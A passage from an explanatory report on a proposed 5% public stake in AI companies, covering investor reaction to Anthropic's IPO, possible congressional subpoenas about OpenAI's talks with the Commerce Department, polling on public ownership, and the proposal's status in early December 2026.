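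Stock market investors don't seem to have expected such a tax either. In June, Axios listed a Democratic victory and Sanders's fund among the political issues to watch in Anthropic's IPO. Anthropic went public about two weeks after the election, and its shares then rose sharply. Many other things affect the share price, but such a rise would be unlikely if many investors feared the bill.

Control of Congress also lets Democrats subpoena documents. They could ask OpenAI and the Commerce Department for records of their talks, which might show what Altman offered and whether anyone connected the offer to the release of GPT-5.6.

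The Quinnipiac poll that NOTUS cited in June measured worry about AI, not support for public ownership. Support would probably depend heavily on how a pollster described the plan. "A yearly dividend from AI" sounds more attractive than "government ownership of AI companies", although the 5% proposal could involve both. People might also answer differently if they knew the dividend from OpenAI's shares would be only a few dollars a year.

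### Where the proposal stood in early December 2026

There was still no public agreement on the reported terms by 5 December 2026, five months after the Financial Times story. Anthropic's board still controlled that company's 5%, and OpenAI planned to go public in 2027. The new Congress was due to meet on 3 January 2027.
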